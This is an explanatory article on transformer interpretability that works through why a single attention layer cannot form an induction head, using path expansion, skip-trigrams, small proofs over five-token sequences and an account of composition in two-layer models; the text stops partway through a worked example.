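# Why one-layer transformers cannot form induction heads

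## Attention heads, the residual stream and the induction task

An induction head is a small part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It continues repeated patterns. If a manual mentions a "Kestrel pump" on its first page and "Kestrel" appears again on its third, an induction head makes "pump" a likelier next word, even if the phrase never occurred in the model's training text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described and named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They trained very small transformers, worked out what the parts computed, and found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. One layer is not enough because of the limited information an attention head has there when it selects which earlier word to draw on.

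Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. They care about induction heads because these were among the first circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour) reverse-engineered in a transformer language model, and because they contribute to in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve as it gets more text. Researchers have not settled how much induction heads contribute. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that they might account for most in-context learning, but *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* found that a model that copied less still developed the ability to produce answers absent from the context at about the usual time.

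### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At every position in a text, the model outputs a probability for each token that might come next.

It starts by looking up each token in a learned table and replacing it with a vector, a list of numbers known as the token's embedding. From then on the model keeps one running vector for each position, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Each layer reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write out the sum that has built up after layer $\ell$:

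$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embeddings, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of the $k$-th attention layer, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of the MLP layer that usually follows it. The MLP layer takes as input $h'_k$, which is $h_{k-1}$ plus the attention output. The first attention layer's input is $h_0$, which contains only the embeddings.

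Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Most of the models in the 2021 work kept a vector of 768 numbers at each position, while each attention head read and wrote through only 64 dimensions. Heads can therefore write to separate parts of the vector without disturbing each other, and the vector at one position can hold information about tokens at other positions.

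After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one number per vocabulary token, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. If nothing happened between embedding and unembedding, the prediction at a position could depend only on the token at that position. Such a model could at best reproduce common word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Attention heads let the model use earlier text by moving information from one position to another.

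### One attention head, step by step

An attention head carries information from source positions to a destination position. We write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at the destination $i$ and $x_j$ for the vector at a source $j$. Training sets the values of the head's four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the head then uses the same matrices at every position of every text. The steps below follow Elhage and colleagues and *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of transformers built by hand.

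1. The head computes a query at the destination, $q_i = W_Q x_i$.
2. It computes a key and a value at every source, $k_j = W_K x_j$ and $v_j = W_V x_j$.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives the attention score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$. The divisor, with $d$ the length of the key, keeps the scores in a manageable range.
4. It sets the score of every position after $i$ to minus infinity. This is the causal mask, and it stops the model from reading ahead to the token it has to predict.
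5. It applies the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one: $\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$.
6. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$.

The softmax step gives a token more weight the further its score is above the others. Suppose the destination is the fifth token, the second token scores 4, and the other four (including the destination, which also counts as a source) score 0. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6, the second token gets a weight of 54.6/58.6, or 93 per cent, so the head attends almost entirely to it. If all five scored the same, each would get 20 per cent and the head would average them equally.

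Elhage and colleagues split this procedure into two circuits. The QK circuit consists of the query and key matrices, which alone determine where the head attends. The OV circuit consists of the value and output matrices, which determine how attending to a token affects the model's output. A head with a "copying" OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. The QK score between $i$ and $j$ depends only on $x_i$ and $x_j$. Other positions affect the attention weight only through the softmax, which normalizes the scores across positions.

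An attention layer contains several heads, typically twelve in the 2021 models, which run in parallel. Each head reads the same vectors, and the layer adds all their outputs to the residual stream together, so no head can read the output of another head in the same layer. The usual textbook description obscures this a little because it joins the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies that by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting the matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same answer as summing the outputs of independent heads. Adding heads to a layer therefore lets the model do more lookups in parallel, but a lookup that starts from the result of another requires a second layer. Heads in the second layer read a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output, which Elhage and colleagues call composition.

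### Where position comes in

Apart from the mask, nothing in the steps above depends on token order. A head attending from the last token of A B C D A would produce the same output for A D C B A, since both sequences contain the same tokens and so give the same keys and values. A model that continues patterns has to tell the two apart, because the first A is followed by B in one and by D in the other. Transformers supply the missing information about order in one of three ways.

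The oldest way to encode position is to add an embedding for each position to the token's embedding at the start, so that the residual stream contains both. Elhage and colleagues' models instead add a position vector, built from sine and cosine waves, just before the multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which puts position into the queries and keys but leaves it out of the values and the residual stream. Rotary encoding, popular in current models, also keeps the residual stream free of position. It rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the position, so the attention score depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

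Under all three schemes, a single head can learn to attend at a fixed distance. With sine and cosine waves, moving one place along the text rotates the position vector, and the QK circuit can encode the rotation that matches the required distance. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that attended mainly by position, including one that attended to the current token or the one just before it.

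If position is encoded in the residual stream, heads can copy it from one position to another, which allows a second way to form an induction head that the other two schemes rule out. In all three schemes, though, the position code contains no information about neighbouring tokens, so the code for position 2 is the same whether position 1 holds "Kestrel" or "the".

### The MLP layer

In most transformers, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows each attention layer. It multiplies the vector at a position by a matrix that makes it longer (commonly four times as long), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original length. Barez and colleagues write this as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The model applies the same operation at each position separately. An MLP can combine information that attention has already brought to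 a position in ways that a weighted sum cannot, but it cannot bring in information from other positions. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step left out of the formulas here, also acts on each position separately.

A "one-layer transformer" is a model with one attention layer, with or without an MLP after it. The MLP runs after the heads have attended, so it cannot affect where they attend. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the models they analyzed, mainly because they had made little progress in understanding MLPs. The omission seems to matter little for simple pattern completion. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a model without MLPs, with two attention layers and one head in each, to supply the label paired with an item earlier in its input, and describes MLPs as neither necessary nor useful for that task.

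### The induction task

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task as follows. The input is a sequence of tokens $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_n$. For each position $i$, find the rightmost earlier position that holds the same token:

$$j_i = \max\{\,j : j < i \text{ and } \sigma_j = \sigma_i\,\}$$

The correct output at $i$ is then $\sigma_{j_i+1}$, the token just after that earlier occurrence. If the token has not occurred before, the correct output is $\bot$, a special symbol for "no answer".

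In the sequence A B C D A, the fifth token is A and the only earlier A is at position 1, so $j_5 = 1$ and the answer is $\sigma_2 = \text{B}$. The first four tokens are all new, so the answer at each of those positions is $\bot$. B is the answer at position 5 only because it follows the first A. Swapping B and C gives A C B D A, which changes the answer at position 5 to C, even though the sequence contains the same tokens and still ends in A.

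"Rightmost" matters as soon as a token has occurred more than once. Yang and colleagues work through a longer sequence under two rules, one that takes the most recent follower and one that takes the most frequent, with ties settled alphabetically:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Most recent follower | ⊥ | ⊥ | C | ⊥ | ⊥ | B | A | A | D | C |
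| Most frequent follower | ⊥ | ⊥ | C | ⊥ | ⊥ | B | A | A | A | C |

(Yang and colleagues output the current token where the table has ⊥.) The rules differ only at position 9. By then, C has been followed by A and later by D. The most-recent rule gives D, while the count rule has a tie, which alphabetical order resolves to A.

Not all induction heads in trained models follow the formal rule. Saanum (2025) tested the induction heads of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts where the repeated token had several possible followers. Some heads favored the last follower, others favored the first, and some used the tokens that had come before the repeated one. The formal task is also stricter than language modelling, because it requires the exact answer at every position of every possible sequence, whereas a head in a language model is useful if it usually makes the right token somewhat more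 probable.

### The task is not the mechanism

The induction task is a mapping from inputs to outputs. An induction head is one way to compute that mapping. It attends to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. The field's terminology blurs this distinction, since Sanford and colleagues call their task the "induction heads task" although its definition doesn't mention heads. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) avoids the problem by using an older name for the same task, associative recall.

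A model can produce the right answer without an induction head. If a text says "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, a model with no attention may output "Obama" because that pair was common in its training data. Olsson and colleagues excluded such cases by testing heads on a sequence of random tokens followed by its own repetition, where knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help. They count a head as an induction head if it shows both prefix matching and copying on this sequence. A head does prefix matching if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it does copying if its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. They found that heads have these properties to varying degrees, with a clear group scoring far above chance.

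Other mechanisms could work even on random tokens, such as Yang and colleagues' solution for finding the most frequent follower. It records at each position which token came before, counts how often each pair of tokens has occurred, and then uses an MLP to compare the counts. On A B C D A, it finds only one pair that starts with A, which is AB, and outputs B without any head selecting the B at position 2 and copying it.

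In a large model, a high score on repeated random tokens shows what a head does on such sequences, but not how it comes to attend to the right place or how it behaves on ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues describe the mechanism in their two-layer models, and *some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, warns against equating that mechanism with the behaviour the test measures. The post points out that the circuit found in 2021 is the minimal way to build an induction head, and that later experiments at Redwood found that the heads use many more paths than that circuit contains, even in a two-layer model.

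Some claims about one-layer transformers concern the induction head mechanism, and others concern the induction task. If one layer cannot supply what an induction head needs, the model may still find the answer by some other means, at least on some sequences. A proof that a one-layer model of a given size cannot do the task rules out every mechanism that would do it exactly, but it does not rule out a model that is right most of the time.

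## What a single attention layer can compute, and the 2021 argument that it is not enough

A one-layer model without an MLP is simple enough to write as a single formula. Elhage and colleagues did so in December 2021 by multiplying out the model's matrices, a step they call path expansion. The formula has one term for every route by which a token can affect the prediction. An induction head depends on information about which token came before the one it is attending to, and none of these routes supplies it.

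### Path expansion

Let $t_j$ be the one-hot vector for the token at position $j$: a list with one entry per vocabulary token, 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns it into the residual stream vector $x_j = W_E t_j$. Each head $h$ then adds its output at the destination $i$, which makes the final vector there

$$x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h x_j$$

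Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and substituting $W_E t_j$ for $x_j$ gives the logits:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, \big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call the term $W_U W_E\, t_i$ the direct path because it takes a token's embedding straight to the unembedding. Like a model with no attention, it can encode only bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. The rest of the formula is a sum with one term per head. No term contains the matrices of two heads, because heads in the same layer cannot receive each other's output as input.

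The matrix in brackets is the head's OV circuit, written in terms of tokens. It has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and its entry for a source token $a$ and an output token $c$ is the amount by which full attention to $a$ would change the logit of $c$. The QK circuit, written the same way, is a matrix of the same shape, $W_E^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h W_E$. Its entry for a destination token $b$ and a source token $a$ is the attention score between them before division by $\sqrt{d}$. In the 2021 models, position adds terms to the scores but doesn't change the OV matrix.

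Each table has roughly 2.5 billion entries, so nobody would run a model this way. But each entry is about particular tokens, which lets a person look up what the head does with them. The formula also shows that everything nonlinear in a one-layer attention-only model happens when the softmax sets the attention weights. If one records these weights from one run and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens.

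If an MLP follows the attention layer, the same expansion applies to the input of each neuron, which is the sum of a contribution from the current token and, for each head, a contribution from each attended token. The neuron's output affects the logits linearly because no further layer follows.

### Skip-trigrams and their errors

A head's two tables together describe three-token patterns. If the current token is B and A occurred earlier, the QK table determines how strongly the head attends to A, and the OV table determines how much attending to A changes the logit of each possible next token C. Elhage and colleagues call the pattern "A … B C" a skip-trigram, where A can be any distance back but B and C are adjacent. They describe a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of one bigram model (the direct path) and several skip-trigram models (the heads).

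They found skip-trigrams by searching the tables for large entries. One was "Israel … K", which makes "nes" more likely, as the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Another makes "lambda" more likely after a dollar sign and a backslash, which begin the code for the Greek letter in the typesetting language LaTeX, if "lambda" has already occurred. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) used a similar method to look for skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark in a single-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights belonged to patterns in which a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", comes before a comma or a colon. Other heads close the quotation.

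Skip-trigrams make a characteristic kind of mistake. For a source $a$, a current token $b$ and an output $c$, a head's effect has roughly the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

so $b$ and $c$ never interact directly. Elhage and colleagues' example is a head that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose that "in" puts a weight of 0.5 on an earlier "keep" and "at" puts a weight of 0.4 on it, and that full attention to "keep" raises the logit of "mind" by 4 and that of "bay" by 3. Multiplying gives the following effects:

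| Current token | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| at | +1.6 | +1.2 |

The head makes the real idioms "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, but it does the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". It can't avoid this because the OV entries for "keep" are the same whichever token attends to it. The direct path can make "bay" unlikely after "in" in general, but it can't apply an extra penalty only when "keep" has occurred. Two heads could avoid the error if one attended to "keep" from "in" and raised "mind", and the other attended from "at" and raised "bay", but that would use a second head for just two idioms. Elhage and colleagues saw such errors frequently and thought accepting them was probably good for the model overall, though they didn't measure the effect on accuracy.

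*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) attributes the error to attention scores linking only two tokens. It proposes a form of attention with an additional score for three tokens at once, so that a head can respond to a whole phrase instead of raising the probability of every token that goes with "keep". Induction also needs a three-way interaction, between the current token, the source token, and the token just before the source.

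### Copying in one-layer models

Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. Their OV tables raise the logit of the token the head attends to and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Their QK tables give high scores to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. If "pump" has occurred and the current token is "water", such a head may attend to "pump" and make it more likely as the next token, because "water pump" is a common phrase.

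Elhage and colleagues counted the copying heads by examining the eigenvalues of each OV table. An eigenvector here is a weighted combination of tokens that the table turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the combination raises its own logits. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and inspecting the tables gave a similar result.

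The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, and the diagonal of an OV table contains each token's effect on its own logit. So if the eigenvalues are mostly positive and large, tokens raise their own logits on average. But Elhage and colleagues point out that a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy, and they treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying rather than proof.

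Copying lets a one-layer model adapt somewhat to its context, since a word becomes more likely once it has appeared, but it works differently from induction. Suppose each word is one token and the manual with the "Kestrel pump" has also mentioned "valve" and "gasket". When "Kestrel" appears for the second time, a copying head scores "pump", "valve" and "gasket" by how well each goes with "Kestrel" in its QK table, which was fixed during training. If "Kestrel" never came before any of the three in the training text, the table gives no particular reason to prefer "pump", even though "pump" followed "Kestrel" earlier in the manual.

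In one special case, copying closely resembles induction. Many tokenizers include the space before a word in its token, so " Ralph" in the middle of a sentence is a single token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark, there is no space, and the same name splits into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialize in such words. When the current token is "R", the head attends to the earlier " Ralph" and raises the probability that "alph" comes next. The model thus uses earlier text to complete the name, as it would with an induction head.

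The head can do this because the token " Ralph" always begins with "R" and ends with "alph". Training can store both facts in the tables, as a high QK entry for "R" and " Ralph" and a high OV entry for " Ralph" and "alph". In "Kestrel pump", nothing in the token "pump" indicates that "Kestrel" came before it. That information is in the text, at the position before "pump", so no table of token pairs learned in training can contain it.

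### The score cannot depend on the token before the source

The 2021 paper left the argument mostly implicit, and Olsson and colleagues stated it in a footnote to their 2022 paper. An induction head has to choose which token to attend to based on the token before it. But a single head computes each attention score from the source and destination alone. The score can reflect the preceding token only if a head in an earlier layer has already written that token's identity into the source's residual stream, which is impossible in the first layer.

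Two five-token sequences turn this into a small proof. In A B C D A, an induction head at position 5 has to attend to position 2, which holds the B that followed the earlier A. In C B A D A, it has to attend to position 4, which holds D. Both sequences have A at position 5, B at position 2 and D at position 4. For a head in the first layer, the softmax gives

$$\frac{\alpha_{52}}{\alpha_{54}} = e^{\,s_{52} - s_{54}}$$

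and both scores are the same in the two sequences, since the tokens and positions that determine them are the same. If the head attends more to position 2 than to position 4 in one sequence, it does so in the other as well. It must therefore fail to favor the right position in at least one of them.

The proof works with any of the usual position encodings, because position 2 has the same encoding in both sequences. It also works however many other heads the layer has and whether or not an MLP follows, since neither affects this head's scores. So no head in a first attention layer can be an induction head in the strict sense of attending to the right place in every sequence. Whether a one-layer model can still solve the induction task by other means depends on what position information the model has and on what it computes after the attention weights.

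### Derivation 1: a model without position information

Suppose first that the model has no position encoding at all. Scores and values then depend only on tokens. Write $b$ for the current token and $n_a$ for the number of times token $a$ has occurred, counting the current position. Collecting the terms that belong to the same token, a head's weighted sum of values becomes

$$\frac{\sum_a n_a\, e^{s(b,a)}\, v_a}{\sum_a n_a\, e^{s(b,a)}}$$

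The formula no longer includes positions, so at the last position, where the causal mask hides no tokens, the output depends on the current token and on how often each token occurs in the sequence, but not on the order of the earlier tokens.

The sequences A B C D A and C B A D A have the same token counts and the same last token, so the model gives the same answer for both, with or without an MLP. The correct answer to the induction task is B for the first and D for the second, so the model gets at least one wrong.

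Because of the mask, heads at earlier positions receive different inputs in the two sequences. At position 2, a head can attend to A and B in the first sequence, and to C and B in the second. At position 3, it can attend to A, B and C in the first, and to the same tokens in reverse order in the second. In a one-layer model, though, the heads' outputs at those positions never reach the last position.

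This derivation holds regardless of the number of heads, the length of the vectors, the numerical precision or the size of the MLP. But it applies only to models without position information, and most transformers have some.

### Derivation 2: one head with any position encoding

Now let scores and values depend on position in any way at all, but allow the model only one head, and no MLP between the head and the unembedding. Two more sequences are needed:

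| Sequence | Positions 1 and 3 | Positions 2 and 4 | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D A | A, C | B, D | B |
| C B A D A | C, A | B, D | D |
| A D C B A | A, C | D, B | D |
| C D A B A | C, A | D, B | B |

Positions 1 and 3 determine where the earlier A is, and positions 2 and 4 determine which letter is next to it, so the answer depends on both pairs.

Let $L$ be the logit of B minus the logit of D at position 5. To rank the correct letter higher each time, the model needs $L > 0$ for A B C D A and C D A B A, and $L < 0$ for C B A D A and A D C B A. The direct path contributes the same amount $d$ in all four cases, since the current token is always an A at position 5. Write $s_j$ for the score of position $j$ and $u_j$ for the amount that full attention to position $j$ would add to $L$. Both may depend on the position and on the token there, but not on the tokens at other source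 positions. Then

$$L = d + \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{s_j} u_j}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{s_j}$$

The denominator $Z$ is positive, so multiplying by it leaves the sign of $L$ unchanged:

$$Z L = \sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{s_j}(u_j + d)$$

Each term in this sum depends on a single source position. Position 5 never changes and contributes a constant $c$. Positions 1 and 3 together contribute $P_{AC}$ if they hold A and C, or $P_{CA}$ if they hold C and A. In the same way, positions 2 and 4 contribute $Q_{BD}$ or $Q_{DB}$. The four requirements become

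$$\begin{aligned}
c + P_{AC} + Q_{BD} &> 0 \\
c + P_{CA} + Q_{BD} &< 0 \\
c + P_{AC} + Q_{DB} &< 0 \\
c + P_{CA} + Q_{DB} &> 0
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the top and bottom lines gives $2c + P_{AC} + P_{CA} + Q_{BD} + Q_{DB} > 0$. Adding the two middle lines shows that the same sum is less than zero. No numbers satisfy both, so no single head with a linear readout can rank the right letter higher in all four cases. Longer vectors and greater precision don't help, because the argument holds for any vector length and any precision. A final layer normalisation without a bias doesn't help either, because it only applies a fixed linear step and divides by a positive number.

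A single head can still get three of the four right. Suppose the values of $e^{s_j}$ for positions 1 to 5 are 0.1, 1.1, 2, 0.1 and 0.1, regardless of the tokens, and the direct path contributes nothing. Suppose also that full attention to B adds 1 to $L$, full attention to D or A subtracts 1, and full attention to C has no effect. In the order of the table, $ZL$ is 0.8, −1.1, −1.2 and −3.1. The model correctly answers B, D and D for the first three, but answers D for the fourth, where the correct answer is B. If C D A B A were rare, the model's accuracy would be high even though it had no general method for the task.

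### What several heads or an MLP change

Derivation 2 needs there to be only one denominator. With two heads, each has its own softmax, and

$$L = d + \frac{N_1}{Z_1} + \frac{N_2}{Z_2}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the two numerators. Clearing the fractions means multiplying by $Z_1 Z_2$, which produces the products $N_1 Z_2$ and $N_2 Z_1$. These contain terms that depend on an odd-numbered and an even-numbered position together, so the sum no longer splits into a $P$ and a $Q$.

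Two heads can solve all four sequences. Both heads copy B and D and write nothing when they attend to A or C. Head 1 gives a score of 20 to an A at position 3, 10 to whatever is at position 2, and 0 or less to everything else. An A at position 3 therefore gets about 22,000 times the weight of position 2, so the head writes almost nothing. If position 3 holds C, the head attends to position 2 and copies the letter there. Head 2 works the same way, with a score of 20 for an A at position 1 and 10 for position 4.

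| Sequence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D A | copies B from position 2 | attends to A, writes nothing | B |
| C B A D A | attends to A, writes nothing | copies D from position 4 | D |
| A D C B A | copies D from position 2 | attends to A, writes nothing | D |
| C D A B A | attends to A, writes nothing | copies B from position 4 | B |

Each head can find the earlier A at only one position, and the layer gets the right answer because the two heads together cover both positions where A might be. The obvious way to extend this to longer texts is to add a head for each additional position, so the layer would have to grow with the text.

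An MLP gets around Derivation 2 in a different way, by making the readout nonlinear. Let a single head put half its weight on position 1 and half on position 2, and let it write one number, with a value of +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. At the last position the model then has

| Sequence | Number written by the head | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D A | 1 | B |
| C B A D A | 0 | D |
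| A D C B A | 0 | D |
| C D A B A | −1 | B |

A linear readout fails here because the answer is B at both ends of the range and D in the middle. The absolute value of $r$ separates the cases, and two neurons are enough to compute it, as $\max(0, r) + \max(0, -r)$. The head has brought enough information about the sequence to the last position for the MLP to work out the answer there, but the head itself hasn't looked up what followed A.

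That is easy when there are only four possible sequences, because one number can tell them apart well enough. In a text of thousands of tokens, the model might need any one of them, and the heads have to compress information about the text into vectors of fixed length and limited precision. Whether a one-layer model can do the task exactly therefore depends on its size. Sanford and colleagues proved that the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Their proof also separates the softmax sums into odd and even positions. Yang and colleagues cite this bound to explain why their hand-built constructions for the task use more than one layer.

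### The dispute over skip-trigrams

In the two-head solution, head 1 copies B from position 2 in A B C D A but not in C B A D A, where the A at position 3 gets nearly all the attention. The effect of one source token depends on which others are present, because the attention weights must add up to one. The head's list of skip-trigrams doesn't show this dependence.

For this reason, some interpretability researchers objected to the 2021 paper's claim that a one-layer attention-only model is an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams. They read the claim as a mathematical statement and argued that, read that way, it is false. Their counterexample has four possible strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter from the first three. Knowing only that the string starts with A, or only that its second letter is C, leaves T and F equally likely. If each earlier letter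 contributed separately to the logits, the contributions would have to satisfy the same contradictory inequalities as in Derivation 2.

A one-layer model with two heads can solve the problem, with one head writing the answer for each input while the other writes nothing. The first head attends to B if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the second letter and writes T for C or F for D. The second head attends to A if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the second letter and writes F for C or T for D.

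With only one head, competition between sources matters less. Multiplying all the logits by $Z$ keeps them in the same order and turns each one into a sum of separate contributions, as in Derivation 2. A set of position-aware skip-trigrams can therefore reproduce the top choice of any single-head model. It can't in general reproduce the probabilities, because these depend on $Z$, which changes with the text.

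The critics also questioned whether one can understand a model by reading its weights. Elhage and colleagues had compared their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a very large linear regression. The critics imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but should do nothing in computer code. It could learn to attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing when it finds them. Someone reading the head's largest skip-trigrams would see the links between nouns but would not know that the head switches off in Python files. In informal checks against a trained language model, skip-trigrams and bigrams described the model moderately well.

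Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, replied that he thinks of this behavior as competition between skip-trigrams. The QK table gives the strength of each skip-trigram in a head, and a stronger one can crowd out a weaker one. He compared this to proteins, where a molecule that binds tightly can block one that binds less tightly. A table of binding strengths is still correct, but its users have to remember that the molecules compete. He said the paper's claim of independence was meant to apply to heads, not to the skip-trigrams within a head. He also granted that he hadn't realized competition could produce behavior like that in the example. A footnote in the paper mentions that the softmax makes attention depend on all the possible sources.

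The critics are right about the mathematics, so calling a one-layer model a list of skip-trigrams isn't enough to show that it can't do induction. Competition between sources can make the weight on one source depend on another, which is how two heads get past Derivation 2. But this competition works only through the softmax denominator, which all of a head's sources share. An extra source with a high score therefore reduces the weights on positions 2 and 4 by the same proportion. The ratio between those weights still depends only on their own scores, so the extra source can't make the head prefer whichever of the two positions directly follows A.

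## How two attention layers form an induction head

A second-layer head scores positions the same way a first-layer head does, by comparing one destination vector with one source vector. But the first layer has already added its output to both vectors, so the vector at B may contain the information that A came before it. The second-layer head can therefore favor B because A precedes it.

In the simplest version, a previous-token head in the first layer copies each token's identity one position forward. When "Kestrel pump" first appears, this head adds "preceded by Kestrel" to the vector at "pump". When "Kestrel" appears again, a second-layer head attends to "pump" because its vector contains that information, and copies it.

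### Three kinds of composition

Write $g$ for a head in the first layer and $h$ for a head in the second, and shorten $W_O W_V$ to $W_{OV}$ and $W_Q^\top W_K$ to $W_{QK}$. Leaving out MLPs, the residual stream vector at position $j$ after the first layer is

$$y_j = x_j + \sum_g W_{OV}^g\,\bar{x}_j^g, \qquad \bar{x}_j^g = \sum_{m \le j} \alpha_{jm}^g\, x_m$$

where $\bar{x}_j^g$ is the average of the vectors that $g$ attends to from position $j$, weighted by attention. Head $h$ computes its queries, keys and values from $y$, so it can pick up what $g$ wrote in any of the three. Elhage and colleagues name the kinds of composition accordingly:

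| Kind | Matrix product | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | $(W_{QK}^h)^\top W_{OV}^g$ | the query at the destination, and so where $h$ attends |
| K-composition | $W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g$ | the key at each source, and so where $h$ attends |
| V-composition | $W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g$ | what $h$ carries from the positions it attends to |

If a product is close to zero, the output of $g$ has almost no effect on $h$ in that respect. This can easily happen, because each head reads and writes only a small part of the residual stream. A two-layer model in which all the products were zero would be a one-layer model with extra heads.

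V-composition leaves the attention weights of $h$ as they were. The part of its output that comes from $g$ is

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}^h\, W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g\, \bar{x}_j^g = \sum_m \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\, \alpha_{jm}^g\Big) W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g\, x_m$$

This is the formula for a single head whose attention weights and OV matrix come from multiplying those of $g$ and $h$. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. A set of exercises from Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which the 2021 paper appeared, builds one out of two previous-token heads. Each head can carry four numbers. The second head uses three for information about the previous token and one for information from two tokens back, which the first head had copied to the previous token's position. The model thus gets a little information from two tokens back without using a whole head for it.

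In a language model, V-composition alone moves information twice but can't find what followed the earlier A. Head $h$ could attend from the last A to the first, since an ordinary score can match equal tokens, and copy whatever $g$ had written there. But the causal mask stops information about B from reaching the position before it. Without the mask, a first-layer head could copy each token's successor back to it, and V-composition would be enough. With the mask, $h$ has to attend to B itself or to some later position that has received information about B. To pick out B by its predecessor, $h$ needs scores that depend on the first layer's output, which come from Q- and K-composition.

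### The score in the second layer

Suppose only one first-layer head $g$ matters. Substituting $y_i$ and $y_j$ into the score of $h$ and multiplying out gives four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sqrt{d}\; s_{ij} = {}& x_i^\top W_{QK}^h\, x_j \\
&+ x_i^\top W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g\, \bar{x}_j^g \\
&+ (\bar{x}_i^g)^\top (W_{OV}^g)^\top W_{QK}^h\, x_j \\
&+ (\bar{x}_i^g)^\top (W_{OV}^g)^\top W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g\, \bar{x}_j^g
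\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the score a first-layer head would compute. The terms below it are the effects of K-composition, Q-composition, and both together.

If $g$ is a previous-token head, $\bar{x}_j^g$ is close to $x_{j-1}$. Writing $x$ as $W_E t$, as in the one-layer formula, turns the K-composition term into

$$t_i^\top M\, t_{j-1}, \qquad M = W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g W_E$$

$M$ is also a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its rows stand for the destination token, but its columns now stand for the token *before* the source. If the diagonal entries are large and the others small, the score is high when $t_{j-1}$ equals $t_i$, which is the condition an induction head needs. No first-layer score has a term that pairs the destination token with the token before the source.

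Elhage and colleagues write it as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. The identity matrix $\text{Id}$ means that the query comes from the destination itself, $A^{h_{-1}}$ is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which shifts the keys by one position, and $W$ does the matching. In a real model, $M$ can't be perfectly diagonal. Queries and keys have only 64 dimensions, far too few to keep 50,000 tokens entirely separate, so a token will also match others to some degree.

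### A B C D A through both layers

The example also needs a start token at position 0, as in Elhage and colleagues' models. Without it, a previous-token head at position 1 could attend only to A itself and would label A as preceded by A. We assume the head writes nothing when it attends to the start token.

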